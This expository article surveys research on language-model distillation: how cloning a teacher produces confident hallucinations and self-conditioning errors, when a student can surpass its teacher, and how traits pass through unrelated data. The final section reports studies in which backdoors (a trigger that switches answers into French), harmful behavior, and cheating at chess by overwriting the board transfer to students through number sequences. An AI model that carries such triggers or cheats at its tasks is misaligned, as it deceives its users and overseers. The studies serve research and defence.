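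The student with the lowest expected log loss writes "let me check" 10% of the time and names each platform 22.5% of the time. Three quarters of its platform answers are wrong, so 67.5% of all its replies are false statements in the clerk's confident wording. A student that wrote "let me check" 90% of the time would be much more useful, but its expected log loss would be 3.33 instead of 1.57.

The student's probabilities are fine, since it gives the four platforms equal chances. Its text is miscalibrated, because a passenger reads "Platform 3" and never sees the 22.5%. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "let me check" 0, the clerk averages 0.9 and the student −0.45. The earlier result, that a student matching the teacher's distribution scores as well as the teacher under every grader, doesn't apply here. It covers graders that use only the prompt and the output, and this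 one also uses the board.

Gao notes that a gap in skill has the same effect as a gap in information. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a student that copies this habit will skip the calculator on sums it can't do. A student that knows more than its teacher will instead look up things it already knows, which wastes effort but is usually less dangerous.

More chat logs won't help, because none of them include the board. Adding the board to the prompt would help, but people rely on so much unstated information that a developer is bound to leave some out, and the student gives no sign when that happens. Querying the clerk doesn't help if the clerk can see the board, since the label is still a platform number. The clerk would have to answer without seeing the board, as the student does.

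A reward that penalizes wrong answers also teaches the student to check. Gao worries that the student may exploit flaws in the reward, so he suggests looking for a penalty that makes calibration easy to change and other behavior hard to change. He attributes hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3 to cloning but reports no experiment. His argument shows that cloning can produce confident falsehoods, but not how many of the falsehoods in real models come from it.

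### Taking one's own guess as evidence

A guess can also distort what the student predicts next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A student without that knowledge reasonably picks each box half the time. But once it has picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the real chance is still 50%, because the chosen box always held the prize in the demonstrations.

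The teacher's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. The student's choice has no such cause. Let θ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens afterwards. The two ways of updating are

$$\text{belief in θ after the teacher's action} \;\propto\; P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

$$\text{belief in θ after the student's own action} \;\propto\; P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

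The update for the student's own action leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, because the student's choice did not depend on θ.

Ortega and colleagues' second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a student starts with a 20% belief in each machine, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief in machine 3 should fall to 8%. If it counts its own choice as evidence, as if the teacher had made it, the choice multiplies the odds by six and the loss divides them by three, so its belief rises to 33%. A second loss on the same machine raises it to 50%.

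Students that made this error settled on the wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, and one of them played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. Students that updated correctly found the best machine in all three of their runs.

A language model conditions on its own tokens in the same way. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to that answer after a customer corrects it. This account fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured if the hidden fact is how careful the writer is, because each wrong total in the text is then evidence of a careless writer. The effect should be small when the prompt already reveals the hidden fact.

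Even a dataset containing every possible sequence wouldn't remove the error, because a teacher who knew the answer made every recorded choice. DAgger-style queries remove it by collecting data in which the student makes the choices. Those choices carry no information about the hidden fact, so the student learns to ignore them. The queries are necessary here even if the student can represent the teacher's policy perfectly. With them, the station chatbot would still guess a platform in its first reply, but it would no longer treat the guess as a fact afterwards.

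### Style without substance

Thinking Machines cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the finding that a student model can learn a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. Gao's argument predicts this. A short factual answer depends on knowledge that is in the teacher's weights but not in the prompt, and a student without that knowledge can still copy the teacher's tone.

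Later student models learned more than tone when they trained on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer. Thinking Machines reports scores on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, so tone does not affect the score. After training on 800,000 prompts with responses from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7%, respectively. A later student with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 86%.

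One likely reason is that a trace shows the student much of what the teacher used to reach the answer, since each line follows from the problem and the lines before it. The year of a battle, by contrast, doesn't follow from anything in the question. More demonstrations can teach the student such facts, but only the ones they contain. The later students also started from stronger models, though, so the traces may not be the only cause.

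### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Behavior cloning aims to reproduce the teacher's distribution. When the model and the teacher have the same information, a perfect copy earns the teacher's average score, but a model can score higher if the part it fails to copy is the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and the teacher gets each one right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered over many wrong values. The teacher completes about 12% of calculations without a mistake, and so does a student that learns this distribution exactly and samples from it. If the same student always writes its most probable token, it completes all of them without a mistake. This amounts to taking a majority vote over the teacher's attempts at each step, where the right value is always the most common choice.

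A student that follows the teacher's most common choice at each step can't filter out a mistake the teacher usually makes. If the teacher makes the same mistake 60% of the time at one step, the student makes it every time. Following the most common choice can also fail on long tasks with a noisy teacher. In Sriraman and colleagues' addition task, behavior cloning learned nothing useful. Students that queried the same teacher on sequences of their own most probable tokens far surpassed it.

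Filtering the teacher's solutions with a checker can also make the student better than the teacher, because the checker adds information about which solutions are right. Problems that the teacher never solves drop out of the data, so filtering mainly makes the student more reliable on problems the teacher sometimes solves.

A student can also learn from several teachers. Xie and colleagues' students recovered nearly all the gains of several experts at once, which probably made them better overall than any single expert. A large student can also stay ahead of a small teacher, but mostly because of what it could already do.

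### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering doesn't always stop a student model from picking up a teacher model's traits, because filters remove only what a person or program can recognize in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their main experiment, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a teacher prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student without that prompt trained on the numbers and came to prefer owls too.

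A shared starting point helps to explain how this is possible. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the effect of each weight on each output. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

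$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

To this approximation, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This is not guaranteed if the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small version of the experiment. The teacher is a network that sorts inputs into ten classes and has extra outputs with no assigned task. The student trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it learns something about the classification task.

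In language models, Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity. The prompt shifts the teacher's activity in one main direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Preferences for animals whose vectors couldn't steer the original model, such as frogs and giraffes, also didn't transfer.

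The effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and on the prompt. One set of students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when it was empty. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights.

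Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did see subliminal learning after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary. A shared origin isn't necessary either, though it makes a large difference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

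Part of the signal can simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used for its first number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Any model can learn such frequencies, which may help explain why some transfer occurs between unrelated models.

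In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred skills and misbehavior between copies of the same model, rather than harmless preferences for animals. In their chess task, the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board.

| What the teacher could or would do | What the student trained on | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
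| Count letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Try to cheat at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

They also gave a teacher a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. In this case, the teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The hardest skill was predicting the outputs of a small random network. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula's. The student needed the teacher's token probabilities to achieve this, and the predictions of a student trained only on sampled tokens explained none of the variation.

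The transfer still happens when the student writes its own training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers give harmful responses, then used those teachers for on-policy distillation on harmless prompts. The students also became misaligned, more so than students trained on the teacher's text with log loss. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, on-policy distillation with reverse KL mostly kept students from copying a teacher's Spanish, so the method's effect on a visible habit doesn't reliably predict its effect on a hidden one. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, the text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. Leaving those names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer, though not always to zero.

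Testing a student only for the teacher's trait can miss a related trait that the student acquired. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favorite color sometimes shifted more toward a different color than toward the teacher's favorite. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find and block a transferred trait without knowing what it is. The method was tested on a single 7-billion-parameter model, and it relies on the trait appearing consistently across tasks, which backdoors are designed to avoid.

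Examining the teacher is therefore at least as important as examining its text, but testing the teacher's behavior isn't enough either. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it.
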